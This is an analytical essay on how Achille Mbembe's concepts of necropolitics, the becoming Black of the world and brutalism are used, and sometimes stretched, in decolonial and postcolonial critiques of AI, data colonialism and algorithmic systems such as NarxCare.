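# Achille Mbembe's influence on decolonial and postcolonial critiques of AI

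## Which of Mbembe's ideas do critics of AI use?

Achille Mbembe is a Cameroonian historian and political theorist who writes about colonial rule, race and the power to kill. He became known for *On the Postcolony* (French 2000), a study of how African states hold power after independence, and the essay "Necropolitics" (2003). He later wrote *Critique of Black Reason* (French 2013, English 2017) and *Brutalism* (French 2020, English 2024). Some scholars argue that artificial intelligence continues colonial relations through the data companies collect, the workers they hire and the people their systems sort. Some of these scholars use concepts from Mbembe's works, while others never mention him.

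"Influence" is ambiguous here, because an author may cite Mbembe, may only share a theme with him, or may be linked to him only by later readers. A shared theme alone is weak evidence of influence, since many other writers also discuss slavery, extraction and the lasting effects of empire.

Three concepts matter most: necropolitics, the "becoming Black of the world" and brutalism. Only brutalism gives computation a central place.

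### Necropolitics

Necropolitics is Mbembe's term for power exercised by deciding who may live and who must die, including by exposing groups to death. He developed it in reply to the French philosopher Michel Foucault. As Henao Castro explains in *Necropolitics*, a commentary that shares its title with Mbembe's essay, Foucault saw European power change in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. The older sovereign had a right to kill, whereas the newer state was mainly concerned with administering the life of the population. Foucault called this biopolitics. He knew that such states went on killing, and he argued that racism made this possible by dividing the population into those who must live and those who must die.

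Mbembe thinks Foucault's concept of biopower leaves out the colony. According to the London Review of Books essay *The Pessimist's Optimist*, he objects that biopower cannot account for situations in which life is subject to "the power of death". Foucault associated modern genocide with a world that biopolitics already dominated, but Mbembe looks further back, to the slave ship and the plantation, and counts slavery as "one of the first instances of biopolitical experimentation". On the plantation, enslaved people have lost their homes, rights over their bodies and any political standing. The owner keeps them alive because their labour has a price, but in a permanently injured condition.

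Mbembe's second example is the colony. The German jurist Carl Schmitt defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the state of exception, in which ordinary law stops applying. For Mbembe, the colonies were permanently in this state. Colonial authorities banned mixed marriages, sterilised people by force and ordered the extermination of indigenous populations, and he sees in this "the first synthesis between massacre and bureaucracy". Settlers and trading companies did much of the killing under loose supervision. Mbembe borrows the term "war machine" from the philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari to describe such half-independent agents, both in the colonies and today. His main contemporary case is the Israeli occupation of Palestine, which he calls the most accomplished form of necropower because it combines the disciplining of individuals, the management of a population and the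 power to kill.

The essay ends with the idea of death-worlds, forms of social existence in which whole populations live under conditions "conferring upon them the status of living dead". Mbembe's definition starts from weapons and the "maximum destruction of persons". Henao Castro reads it more widely, as covering two ways of producing death that reinforce each other. One is taking life, through massacres, extrajudicial killings and enforced disappearances. The other is letting people die, through wrecked infrastructure, unlivable surroundings or life-threatening austerity. The wider reading is reasonable because the definition includes the words "conditions of life", but it makes the concept much easier to apply.

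Mbembe offers no checklist. Still, his account yields three conditions that anyone who calls an algorithm necropolitical ought to be able to show:

1. Some power decides. It may be a state, an army, a company or several of these together, but someone has authority over who faces the danger.
2. The decision exposes people to death, either directly or by holding them in conditions likely to kill them.
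3. The decision rests on a division of people that marks some as disposable, so that their deaths count for little.

A program that unfairly turns down job applicants would meet the first condition and perhaps part of the third, but it would fail the second unless the refusal puts lives at risk. Henao Castro reports a criticism that bears on this restriction. Shatema Threadcraft objects that Mbembe pays too little attention to the state's part in producing both bodily harms short of death and violence beyond what killing requires. Jared Sexton makes a separate objection, that the concept's treatment of slavery cannot explain slavery's aftermath or the forms of terror peculiar to anti-Black violence.

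The 2019 book *Necropolitics*, a translation of *Politiques de l'inimitié* (2016), extends the argument to liberal democracies. According to the London Review of Books, Mbembe argues that necropolitics is not the opposite of democracy. In his account, democracies have always relied on brutality that took place out of sight, and the United States long considered slavery compatible with its democracy. A critic who accepts this argument can look for necropolitics in the ordinary institutions of a country at peace.

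### The becoming Black of the world

The second concept, Mbembe's thesis of the becoming Black of the world, concerns what power makes of people while they are alive. It holds that risks once imposed on enslaved Africans now threaten all subordinate humanity. The thesis depends on his account of race. Mbembe denies that race exists as a physical or genetic fact and instead examines its effects. For people of African origin, he argues, race dissolves human beings into "things, objects, and merchandise". To produce Blackness is to produce "a body of extraction", wholly exposed to a master who takes as much profit from it as possible.

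The enslaved person was therefore both a human being and a commodity. *Metamorphic Humanity*, Olla's review of the book, treats this movement between person and object as the centre of Mbembe's argument and quotes his terms for it, "human-merchandise, human-metal, and human-money".

*In Conversation*, Mbembe's exchange about the book with the theorist David Theo Goldberg, contains his clearest explanation of why the condition could spread. He argues that capitalism has no limits and breaks taboos, including the one against treating a person as a thing. Atlantic slavery broke that taboo for Black people, but nothing in the logic of the system confines the breach to them, so the process "could be universalized". He calls this a distinct possibility, especially in the present phase of capitalism.

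The book's introduction connects this possibility with digital technology. Olla highlights its argument that people under neoliberalism have to turn themselves into saleable goods and keep remaking themselves to suit the market. Olla also notes its argument that capital increasingly abandons workers it once exploited, since artificial intelligence and digital platforms can replace their labour. In the *BAR Book Forum*, Atanasoski and Vora quote Mbembe's general claim that the risks Black slaves ran in early capitalism have become "the norm for, or at least the lot of, all subaltern humanity". "Subaltern" means subordinate, and "or at least the lot of" narrows the claim considerably, so Mbembe is not saying that everybody now lives as the enslaved did.

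A page later, Mbembe raises the possibility that human beings will become "animate things made up of coded digital data", the remark most directly relevant to critics of data. Atanasoski and Vora, who write on race and robots, value this idea because Mbembe presents digital technology as a later stage of a process that began with slavery. Phrases such as "Fourth Industrial Revolution" instead present it as a clean break with older exploitation.

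The remark is suggestive but thin. Olla uses it as her example of Mbembe's hyperbole. She asks which forms of power are dehumanising which populations, and whether some racism still singles out Black people in particular. If everyone subordinate is becoming Black, the concept may no longer capture what is specific to the people it started from. David Marriott's *The becoming-black of the world?* centres on this issue. The analogy holds in that slavery and data harvesting both treat a person as a source of value for somebody else, but it cannot show that the two are similarly severe or that one caused the other.

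Mbembe himself limits the argument that people become things. In the conversation with Goldberg, he insists that enslaved Africans never stopped making language, ritual and memory, or wanting to be free, and that something in the human can never become an object. This gives the thesis a hopeful side. The London Review of Books reads it more as a question about how Black people survived dehumanisation, and what others might learn from them, than as a prophecy of universal enslavement.

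### Brutalism

In a 2017 essay for the Mail & Guardian, *The digital age erases the divide between humans and objects*, Mbembe also writes about people who seem to want to be more like objects. He observes that modern projects of emancipation rested on a firm distinction between people and things. Phones and screens now act as extensions of the self, and companies profit by capturing their users' attention. He treats this partly as a loss, but he also argues that older African cultures already understood objects as charged with energy and people as made up of many kinds of being, so that precolonial Africa "was digital before the digital".

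*Brutalism* places that fusion of people and machines within a much darker account of power. Mbembe uses "brutalism" to mean a form of power that extracts from, breaks down and exhausts bodies and the Earth, partly through computation. He takes the term from the architectural movement, which dates from the 1950s and displayed raw materials, especially concrete. According to the London Review of Books, his analogy is that architecture and politics both arrange materials and bodies, and that brutalist power reduces everything to matter. But Mbembe emphasises tearing down. Ekotto's review of the book, *A Dream of Another World*, quotes his description of "an age gripped by the planetary-scale pathos of demolition" and highlights the words "fracturing and fissuring", which Mbembe himself emphasises.

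Mbembe describes extraction as a process that exhausts natural resources, pollutes water and air, and wears out human bodies. He also argues that some people are not worth exploiting because they have neither saleable skills nor money. He regards them as capitalism's surplus, and says states push them into camps, slums and prisons.

He calls the second part borderisation, the process that turns a border from a line between two countries into a space of exclusion and violence. This space is open to some travellers and closed to others, and people can face it far from any frontier. Ekotto describes the resulting division as one between solvent and insolvent people, and between those who are mobile and those who merely wander. Mbembe's "border-bodies" are the excluded people, whose race and class expose them to constant calculation and surveillance, while data and capital cross the same frontiers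 easily.

In the book, computation is thus both a practical tool for measuring, tracking and sorting people and a way of understanding the world. Ekotto reads Mbembe's "digital reason" as reviving an old fantasy of omnipotence by reducing the universe to sets of data that people can manipulate. An essay in Eurozine defines digital computation as a technical system for capturing and processing data, a force that produces subjects and objects which machines can code and store, and an institution. Brutalism goes further and assumes that "the distinction between the living and machines no longer exists".

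Reviewers have found *Brutalism* difficult to read. The London Review of Books reviewer criticises its layered metaphors, its repetition of passages from earlier works, and the number of ideas, which makes a coherent vision hard to make out. Ekotto, whose review is more favourable, compares parts of it to scrolling through "some sort of academic darknet". This difficulty matters for anyone who borrows the concept of brutalism, which is closer to a picture in which mines, borders and databases belong together. It is not clear what evidence would count against that picture, whereas necropolitics can be tested against a given case because the concept specifies what would have to be true.

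### Racism that calculates

Mbembe's most direct statement about algorithms is *Ways of seeing*, a short op-ed written for Africa Day in the Daily Maverick. Because racism in South Africa survived the repeal of racist laws, Mbembe infers that racism does not depend on such laws and can mutate. He thinks it is now "fast becoming algorithmic and computational". Organisations mine metadata to measure and forecast, which also lets them establish patterns of behaviour, pick out anomalies and discriminate. He expects that algorithms, statistics and modelling will increasingly be used to invent the racial "Other".

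This is stronger than the claim that software inherits its makers' prejudices. If Mbembe is right, calculation can create racial categories as well as apply existing ones. A system that finds a pattern and treats the people who fit it as suspect may create a group that did not exist before. However, the op-ed examines no particular system and gives no case in which this happened. It is a forecast, and critics who cite it to show that AI already does this need other evidence.

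Mbembe does not ask anyone to give up the technology, and he writes that demonising it leads to a "cul-de-sac". He wonders whether civil society could claim mass computing power as a basic right and use it against racism. He also wants people to invent other ways of counting and measuring, and to recognise what cannot be computed.

### Postcolonial and decolonial thought

Critics of AI who work with colonial history draw on two traditions, postcolonial and decolonial thought. Postcolonial thought developed largely in literary and historical studies at English-speaking universities from the late 1970s. Edward Said and Gayatri Chakravorty Spivak are among its best-known figures. It examines how European empires, above all in Asia, Africa and the Middle East, affected culture, knowledge and identity, and which of these effects remained after independence.

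Decolonial thought comes mainly from Latin America and starts its history of colonialism with the conquest of the Americas. Its key term is coloniality, which the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano coined for patterns of power and knowledge that outlast formal colonial rule. He argued that the conquerors ranked people by race, assigned work according to that ranking and made European knowledge the standard for everyone else, and that the ranking remained after colonial government ended. The modernity/coloniality school, a mainly Latin American group that includes Quijano and the Argentine scholar Walter Mignolo, formed around this idea. Its members hold that European modernity and coloniality cannot be separated, and much decolonial writing on AI takes its concepts from them.

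Mbembe fits comfortably into neither the postcolonial nor the decolonial tradition, although readers often place him in the postcolonial one. According to the London Review of Books, he objects that postcolonial studies reduces the history of whole societies to the trauma of colonisation, casts their members as victims, and dwells on the difference between Europe and its others, whereas he wants a politics of common humanity. He also differs from Mignolo, who sees a return to Indigenous systems of knowledge as the way to decolonise. Mbembe objects to the ways race, power and technology have shut Black people out of modernity, not to modernity itself. In *Out of the Dark Night* (2021), he calls decolonisation "disenclosure", the removal of enclosures and borders.

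Mbembe writes that it would be a mistake to think the regime of the slave trade and the plantation colony is behind us, and Quijano could have agreed. But Mbembe reaches this view through Foucault, Frantz Fanon and African American thought, and he draws a different conclusion about what to do with modern technology. A critic of AI who describes data extraction as a continuation of colonial power could have learned that from either man, and readers can tell which one only from the citations.

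## Do "Decolonial AI" and the data colonialism thesis draw on Mbembe?

Neither "Decolonial AI" nor the data colonialism thesis depends on Mbembe. *Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) never mentions him, in the text or the reference list. *The decolonial turn in data and technology research* (Couldry and Mejias, 2021) quotes him in a footnote, as someone who anticipated one of its points. This leaves open how close the two arguments come to his, and whether the footnote quotes him fairly.

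### Algorithmic coloniality

Shakir Mohamed and William Isaac were researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Marie-Therese Png was at the University of Oxford. They wrote "Decolonial AI" largely for people who build AI. They start from Quijano's concept of coloniality, which they sum up, following the Zimbabwean historian Sabelo Ndlovu-Gatsheni, as what survives colonialism. Algorithmic coloniality is their term for the colonial patterns of power that algorithms and the institutions around them reproduce. They distinguish three forms of harm and illustrate them with five "sites of coloniality", which are present-day inequalities with a colonial history.

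Algorithmic oppression is the unjust subordination of one group to another through automated and predictive decision-making systems. Examples include predictive policing in New Delhi, biometric identity schemes in India and Kenya, face recognition that fails to detect Black faces, and hate-speech filters that mark Black vernacular as toxic. Mohamed and colleagues think that research on algorithmic fairness has mostly left out the history behind such failures.

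In algorithmic exploitation, the industries around AI take unfair advantage of people who are often already marginalised. This happens in ghost work, where remote workers label training data for very low pay, and in beta-testing, where organisations try out early software on real users. The consultancy Cambridge Analytica tested its election tools in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017, partly because both countries had weaker data protection law than Britain. Mohamed and colleagues say the company meant to use the tools later in British and American elections. The dates fit Nigeria better than Kenya, since the company had already worked on the 2016 American election.

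Algorithmic dispossession occurs when rules and policies concentrate power, assets or rights in the hands of a minority. "Decolonial AI" identifies two sites where this happens, AI governance and international development. At the 2019 G20 summit, for example, India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign a declaration on data flows because they did not see their interests reflected in it. Its concern about development work is that projects promoted as "AI for Good" will repeat the paternalism of earlier aid.

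The evidence for a colonial connection is direct for Cambridge Analytica, which sought out weak legal protection, and less direct for ghost work. Mohamed and colleagues point out that many ghost workers live in former colonies, but low wages and lax labour law would attract the same companies to a poor country that was never a colony. They answer that economists have tied present inequality to past colonial activity. They also concede that the work brings income and flexibility.

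They propose three tactics, a word they choose because they do not expect a conclusive solution:

- **A critical technical practice.** The idea comes from the AI researcher Philip Agre, who wanted engineers to question their hidden assumptions while they build a system. The authors apply it to fairness, safety, diversity and policy, and to the use of AI itself against discrimination.
- **Reverse tutelage.** Here the centre learns from the periphery. In one of their examples, people affected by a system for scoring toxic language exposed its faults, and the developers documented improvements in later releases.
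- **Renewed "affective and political communities".** Developers should replace benevolence with solidarity and support grassroots groups such as Data for Black Lives and the Deep Learning Indaba, a network of African researchers.

### A family resemblance

"Decolonial AI" does not draw on Mbembe, so any kinship with him is thematic. Its reference list contains two works each by Quijano, Mignolo and Fanon, and one each by Ndlovu-Gatsheni and the philosopher Nelson Maldonado-Torres. The paper takes the concept of coloniality from Quijano and Maldonado-Torres, and the ideal of a world with many legitimate ways of knowing from Mignolo. It cites Fanon when discussing colonial psychology, economic inequality and political love. It also draws on African thought, citing the Kenyan novelist Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o on language and the philosopher Mogobe Ramose on Ubuntu, an African ethics of community.

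"Decolonial AI" and Mbembe's work overlap substantially in one place, where both link slavery to experimentation. "Decolonial AI" connects nineteenth-century medical experiments on enslaved women to the Tuskegee study of untreated syphilis in Black men, and then to the data company Palantir's trial of predictive policing in New Orleans. Mbembe sees slavery itself as an early experiment in managing life. But "Decolonial AI" cites Harriet Washington's *Medical Apartheid*, a book about experiments on Black Americans, for this history, so it need not have come from Mbembe. Both also draw on Fanon, which could explain other similarities without any influence between the two.

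The clearest difference is that Mbembe puts the power to kill at the centre of colonial rule, whereas "Decolonial AI" is mostly about unfair treatment, low pay and exclusion from decisions. The paper mentions lethal autonomous weapons early on, when it criticises the first AI ethics guidelines for ignoring how conflict zones in developing countries would feel the risks first, but it does not pursue the subject.

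### Data as a new landgrab

Mohamed and colleagues say that algorithmic coloniality builds on data colonialism, a thesis that the media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias set out in *The Costs of Connection* (2019). Couldry and Mejias argue that extracting value from human life through data is a new stage of colonialism, not a metaphor for it.

Couldry and Mejias follow historians such as Sven Beckert, who places slavery and the plantation at the core of capitalism's history, whereas traditional Marxists regarded them as a primitive phase that industrial capitalism left behind. Beckert argues that close control of workers had its first great success on the cotton plantations of the American South. Couldry and Mejias reason that if the colonial seizure of land, resources and labour made industrial capitalism possible, a comparable seizure today could prepare the next form of capitalism.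 Companies now seize daily life by converting it into data for profit.

Other writers make more limited claims. The geographer Jim Thatcher and colleagues introduced the term "data colonialism" in 2016, but only as a metaphor. Michael Kwet uses "digital colonialism" to describe how American technology companies extend an older economic imperialism in the Global South, particularly in southern Africa. Couldry and Mejias, by contrast, think that data extraction is colonial in rich countries as well as poor ones, and that it has two centres, China and the West. They add that its consequences are worst where it overlaps with the legacy of the older colonialism.

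Their decolonial theory comes mainly from Latin America. They rely on Quijano and also cite Mignolo, Maldonado-Torres and the philosopher Enrique Dussel. Decolonial thinking about knowledge also starts from writers such as Ngũgĩ, Ndlovu-Gatsheni and Mbembe, who play little part in their account.

Couldry and Mejias are open to an objection from within the school they chose. For Quijano and Mignolo, colonial power rested on Europe's claim to see the world objectively and to judge everyone else's knowledge from that position. Couldry and Mejias put the taking of resources first. A government could therefore accept their whole diagnosis and pass a law that keeps its citizens' data at home without challenging Europe's claim to objectivity. The objection is fair about their emphasis, though they also insist that struggles over data are struggles over knowledge. That emphasis helps explain why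 they named the thesis after colonialism rather than coloniality.

### Footnote 10

Couldry and Mejias cite Mbembe in a footnote to their argument that data colonialism can happen anywhere. They combine three phrases from pages 5 and 6 of *Critique of Black Reason*. In the first, Mbembe raises the possibility that people will turn into things made of digital data. Couldry and Mejias place this within a "new collusion between the economic and biological". They then quote his statement that the term "Black", which once referred only to the condition of people of African origin, "has been generalized". They conclude that Mbembe affirms the global nature of the struggle against data colonialism.

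In *Critique de la raison nègre*, Mbembe (2013) uses the phrase "complicité inédite de l'économique et du biologique" (an unprecedented collusion of the economic and the biological) to define what he calls zoning, by which he means militarised borders, broken-up territories, and spaces inside existing states where private armed groups or foreign armies rule. He mentions data about a page later, as a still more characteristic sign that capitalism is merging with animism, the habit of treating objects as alive. Anyone who knew only the footnote would wrongly think that the collusion consisted in turning people into data.

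Couldry and Mejias's footnote also uses an ellipsis in place of a parenthesis that explains what the Black condition was. According to the English edition, which the reference site Global Social Theory quotes at length, that condition consisted of various forms of depredation, the loss of all power of self-determination and, above all, the loss of "the future and of time". These are the features to look for when deciding whether data extraction spreads that condition. A person whose phone sends her movements to an advertiser has lost some control over her life, but not all power of self-determination.

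Translation adds to the difficulty. In the French, the name "Nègre" no longer refers *only* ("ne renvoie plus seulement") to the condition of people of African origin. The English "has been generalized" sounds more like a finished process.

The footnote supports only the claim that by 2013 Mbembe expected a condition first imposed on Africans to spread across the planet, and that he connected this with digital data. He was describing neoliberalism, however, and called the transformation of people into data a possibility. The passage does not show that data extraction is a form of colonialism, and Couldry and Mejias added the idea of a struggle against data colonialism themselves.

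It is unclear whether *The Costs of Connection* or Couldry and Mejias's later book *Data Grab* (2024) cites Mbembe. The 2021 article does not settle this, since one footnote does not show what the two books cite. The two articles also cannot show how often decolonial research on AI cites him, which would require counting citations across many bibliographies.

### Does colonialism require violence?

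In 2019 the communication scholars María Soledad Segura and Silvio Waisbord rejected the term "data colonialism". According to Couldry and Mejias, Segura and Waisbord argued that datafication, the conversion of social life into data, has not unfolded in Latin America as it has in Europe and North America because the region's information infrastructure is weaker. Couldry and Mejias accept that the process is uneven, but answer that China achieved intense datafication in less than half a century and that American companies are now building the missing connections in many countries.

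Segura and Waisbord also argue that the methods of datafication are not colonial, because colonisers used brutal physical violence and platforms do not. They prefer the term "data extractivism", which describes the exploitation without claiming that it is a form of colonialism.

Couldry and Mejias agree that physical violence is a point of difference but dispute what follows from it. They argue that as colonial relations developed, other methods replaced physical violence, including law and supposedly scientific data collection. The methods of colonialism always varied, but a few people continued to claim the world's resources and justified that claim by treating their own outlook as universal reason.

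One weakness of this reply is that Couldry and Mejias compare data extraction to the original landgrab, which was violent, but take their examples of gentler methods from the colonial administration that followed. "Replaced" is also too strong, because colonial governments that kept records also went on killing. The reply will convince only readers who already define colonialism by the claim to resources rather than the means of taking them. The dispute is therefore largely about a definition, and the term "data extractivism" has the advantage of not depending on how it is settled. "Data colonialism" adds an account of where the extraction came from, but that account is useful only if the parallel with the landgrab holds.

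Mbembe's work fits Couldry and Mejias's thesis poorly here, since he regards violence as central to colonial rule. Necropolitics fits badly for the same reason. It requires a power that exposes people to death, whereas a platform that profits from its users' attention needs them alive and active. The plantation is a closer comparison, because the owner kept enslaved people alive for their value, but he controlled them through terror. Mbembe thinks necropolitics is spreading. According to the London Review of Books, he warns that the condition of the colonies is rapidly becoming that of all subaltern humanity. But that account describes the spread of lawless power and war, and most data extraction involves neither.

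Mbembe's idea of the "becoming Black of the world" fits data colonialism better because it is about turning people into sources of value, which does not require killing them. But Couldry and Mejias describe an economy that can extract value from anyone's life, while Mbembe writes that the tragedy for the multitude today is that capital can no longer exploit them at all and abandons them as superfluous. The two views are compatible if a person can be useless as a worker and still valuable as a source of data, though the footnote does not mention this tension.

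### Blackness without Black people

David Marriott's 2018 review essay, *The becoming-black of the world?*, contains two objections that bear on this use of Mbembe. Marriott argues that Mbembe separates blackness from actual Black people and makes it the name of a technical condition that all kinds of surplus populations share. He also finds it disturbing that Mbembe seems to imply that, if being in debt and unneeded is the great tragedy of the present, exploitation as a slave was a better fate.

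The second objection depends on a doubtful reading of Mbembe. His remark about the tragedy of no longer being exploited comes just after he says that there are no more workers as such, and he then contrasts the new indebted subject with the alienated subject of early industrialisation. He is therefore comparing today's abandoned people with factory workers, not with slaves. A few pages later he writes that the Black person is the only human being in the modern order whose flesh became a thing and whose mind became merchandise, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that slavery was the milder fate.

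The charge of separating blackness from Black people is harder to answer. The best reply starts from Mbembe's account of blackness. In the conversation with Goldberg, Mbembe calls blackness a matter of history, even of contingency, rather than of what people essentially are, and he writes in the book that Blackness "is constantly produced". If a history of extraction produced this condition for one group, a similar history could produce it for others.

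Mbembe also limits the claim in ways the footnote does not show. Besides confining it to subaltern humanity, he calls the universalisation "tendancielle", meaning it is a tendency. He does not expect racism to fade as the condition spreads, but asks whether it will re-form in a new language about the human species. He notes that many countries already practise a "racism without races", which lets them discriminate while making the discrimination hard to name.

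This answers the charge that Mbembe has forgotten anti-Black racism, but it does not show that the tendency exists. Marriott complains that Mbembe never maps out his bold claim, and Mbembe does not say in the introduction which populations are becoming Black or how to measure this. Olla defends the thesis as "an invitation constructed through hyperbole" to think about African history's place in the present. This reading is sensible, but it makes the thesis poor evidence for a claim about what data companies are doing.

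Couldry and Mejias chose Mbembe's most sweeping sentence and left out his qualifications, so Marriott's objection applies more to their footnote than to the book. In their more careful main text, they predict that data extraction will divide people in new ways that extend the racism inherited from colonialism. They develop this position from Quijano and from research on racial capitalism, which studies how capitalism has been organised through race.

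## How is necropolitics applied to algorithms, and does it fit?

Critics who apply necropolitics to algorithms mostly write about welfare, medicine, policing, borders and war rather than social media platforms. The concept fits the software that the Israeli army has used to pick people to bomb. But much of the discussion in two of the fullest applications is about systems that nobody has shown to be deadly.

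### From sorting to abandonment

*Deep Learning and Human Disposability* (McQuillan, 2022) adapts the argument of Dan McQuillan's book *Resisting AI*, which has a chapter called "Necropolitics". McQuillan, who teaches creative and social computing, starts with how machine learning turns messy information about people into a decision boundary, a line with each person on one side or the other. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments cut public services while more people needed them, so a tool that could rank claimants became attractive. McQuillan thinks such tools change the service as well as speeding it up, by letting officials attach new conditions to a benefit and narrow who qualifies. In his account, AI becomes a form of rationing and helps reproduce the scarcity it was supposed to manage.

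McQuillan draws on Schmitt's legal concept of the state of exception to argue that AI creates partial versions of it, which he calls "algorithmic states of exception". A person can lose a service or a right by crossing a statistical threshold, without knowing that it happened or having any way to object. His model is the no-fly list. Under a leaked American guide, officials did not need "concrete facts" to put somebody on the list, only a suspicion as clear as circumstances permitted. He writes that correlation is the algorithmic equivalent of this suspicion.

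Exclusion then turns into abandonment. Politicians justify special measures by presenting the excluded as a threat, and people's expendability, which results from policy, comes to look like a personal trait. For McQuillan, the most basic decision boundary separates those who can live from those "who must be allowed to die". He concludes that AI "will thus become" what Mbembe calls necropolitics, which McQuillan describes as "making live/letting die".

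That description is closer to Foucault, who used almost the same words for biopolitics. McQuillan means organised neglect, in which a state underfunds housing or health care and lets preventable deaths happen. This matches Henao Castro's broad reading of Mbembe, but it leaves out the weapons with which Mbembe's definition begins.

McQuillan's evidence of actual deaths comes mainly from Britain. During the first wave of Covid-19, guidelines classed patients with autism or learning disabilities as "frail", which gave them lower priority for ventilators, and some doctors sent blanket do-not-resuscitate notices to disabled people. He also cites an estimate of 120,000 excess deaths linked to the first years of austerity. These cases come close to necropolitics, but none of them, as he describes them, involves an algorithm. He notes that the hundreds of AI tools built for the pandemic made no real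 difference. The deaths he describes therefore followed from human decisions, and he predicts that AI will extend the same logic.

One of McQuillan's policing examples does connect software with a killing. ShotSpotter uses street microphones and software to detect gunshots, and a human analyst then decides whether to send police. Officers arrive expecting an armed person, and McQuillan links the resulting tense encounters to the death of Adam Toledo, a thirteen-year-old whom Chicago police shot while he was complying with their instructions. The software exposed people in the area to armed police, but it did not select the person they shot.

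### NarxCare

McQuillan's medical example is NarxCare, a commercial platform that American doctors and pharmacists use when they prescribe or dispense opioids. It grew out of databases that states set up to monitor prescriptions of controlled drugs. Law enforcement, prescribers and dispensers all had access to these databases, according to *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* (2023). *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024* (2025) reports that 52 of 54 American monitoring programmes have adopted NarxCare.

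The platform gives each patient an Overdose Risk Score from 0, for someone with no history of prescription drugs, to 999. According to *Exploration of Overdose Risk Score and Postoperative Complications and Health Care Use* (2021), a study of knee-replacement patients, the score is based on the patient's use of opioids, sedatives and stimulants, the doses, any overlap between prescriptions, and the number of prescribers and pharmacies involved. The study calls the score reliable, but outsiders have trouble checking this because the algorithm is proprietary and, as *Automated opioid risk scores* (2023) points out, the company does not publish its data sources.

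Doctors use the score when choosing a treatment, and pharmacists use it when deciding whether to dispense the drug. McQuillan reports that many states require them to consult such databases or face professional sanctions, and that the system also analyses data about their prescribing. A doctor who overrules a high score therefore takes a personal risk.

The owner of a sick dog can be mistaken for a patient who collects drugs from several sources, because vets often prescribe opioids and sedatives for dogs in the owner's name. McQuillan says that people with painful conditions such as endometriosis have been refused medication by hospitals and their own doctors as a result. He adds that risk systems have treated past sexual abuse as a predictor of addiction, which punishes victims a second time. The inputs listed in the knee-replacement study include nothing of that kind, so it is unclear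 whether this criticism applies to NarxCare's score.

Better evidence appeared after McQuillan wrote. Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, rebuilt the scoring models from technical specifications and ran them on prescription and insurance records. They measured precision, the share of flagged patients who have the problem the model predicts. Their models scored between 0.01 and 0.32, compared with a reported benchmark of 0.75, so even the best model was wrong about roughly two out of three people it flagged. The company's own version may do better than these reconstructions, and precision tends to be low whenever the predicted event is rare. Still, a pharmacist who treats a high score as grounds for refusal would often refuse the wrong person.

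NarxCare meets the first of the three conditions for calling an algorithm necropolitical, because identifiable powers decide. States require the check, a company calculates the score, and a doctor or pharmacist acts on it. Each bears only part of the responsibility, but Mbembe's account allows for several agents working together.

The score fails the second condition on the evidence McQuillan gives. The harm he describes is untreated pain. Patients who lose a prescription might turn to street drugs or suicide, and a pattern of such deaths would change this conclusion, but he doesn't present one. The score is also meant to prevent deaths. In 2021, 106,699 people in the United States died of drug overdoses, most of which involved an opioid. If the score prevents some of these deaths while leaving other patients in pain, Foucault's biopolitics describes it better than necropolitics does.

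The case is mixed on the third condition. The score divides patients, and McQuillan is right that it can single out people with complex needs and leave them with less care. But a high score marks somebody as a danger to themselves or as a suspect, which is not the same as marking them as disposable. The evidence would be stronger if officials knew the score was wrong about many patients and kept requiring it anyway, because that would show indifference.

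### How much of this is about AI?

In their review of *Resisting AI*, Stürmer and Carrigan complain that McQuillan's claims about AI's social effects lack detailed technical analysis. They find his explanations of machine learning "brilliantly clear" but think the political argument makes little use of them and mostly repeats older criticisms of bureaucracy. George (2024), reviewing the same book, credits it with a "robust technical understanding". The two reviews are compatible, because someone can explain a technology well without showing that it causes the harm.

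The NarxCare case supports Stürmer and Carrigan. A clerk using paper records could also mistake a dog's prescription for its owner's, and the system is opaque partly because a company keeps it secret, which has nothing to do with machine learning. McQuillan's best reply is that he defines AI to include the institutions and ideologies around the algorithms, so by his definition a criticism of bureaucracy is also a criticism of AI. But his forecast depends on AI making things worse than bureaucracy already did, and he needs evidence like Wang and colleagues' to show that.

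The argument also covers only part of AI. Schneider, reviewing *Resisting AI*, suspects that many people will not recognise their own experience of chatbots in McQuillan's account of necropolitics. But he thinks the account directs attention to the right places, such as heavily policed streets and border crossings watched by drones.

### Data necropolitics

Antonio Pele, a legal scholar at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro, named the idea "data necropolitics". *Data Necropolitics* (Pele, 2022) uses the term for both the killing of individuals and "a predatory/digital form of governance" that produces social violence, vulnerability and, eventually, "(social) death". A longer paper, *On Facial Recognition, Regulation, and "Data Necropolitics"* (Pele and Mulholland, 2023), keeps this definition.

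Pele and Mulholland derive data necropolitics from a sentence in which Mbembe speaks of "the generalized instrumentalization of human existence" and the physical destruction of people and whole populations. They treat the two halves as two forms of necropolitics, one that uses people up through exploitation and one that destroys them, either physically or by denying them basic rights. They write that data necropolitics "oscillates" between the two. But Mbembe joined the halves with "and". If either is enough, any system that exploits people qualifies, including most of what Couldry and Mejias call data colonialism. Pele thinks his concept goes further than theirs because it also covers what he calls "techno philanthropic capitalism", in which companies arrive as benefactors, with donated equipment and free trials.

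The legal half of the paper compares the European Union with Brazil. The EU's AI Act, as the European Commission proposed it in 2021, would have barred police from using real-time facial recognition in public places except to search for victims, prevent imminent threats such as terrorist attacks, and find suspects in serious crimes. Brazil's 2018 data protection law covers images of faces as biometric data and lets people request a review of fully automated decisions, but it doesn't mention facial recognition. A Brazilian AI bill then before the Senate consisted mostly of principles. Pele and Mulholland argue that companies from Europe, China, Israel and the United States use such gaps to test technology in the Global South in ways the North forbids. The exceptions in the EU proposal make the contrast less sharp than they suggest.

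The paper's Brazilian examples are uneven. From 2018, São Paulo's metro collected passengers' facial data without their consent. During the pandemic, a charity planned to use facial recognition to register up to two million recipients of food parcels. Twenty cities have tried facial recognition in policing. These are worrying uses of data on poor people, but courts shut down the metro's system in 2021 and the charity dropped its plan after public criticism, so Brazil evidently had some protections that worked. The paper also doesn't show that the metro or charity project put anyone's life at risk.

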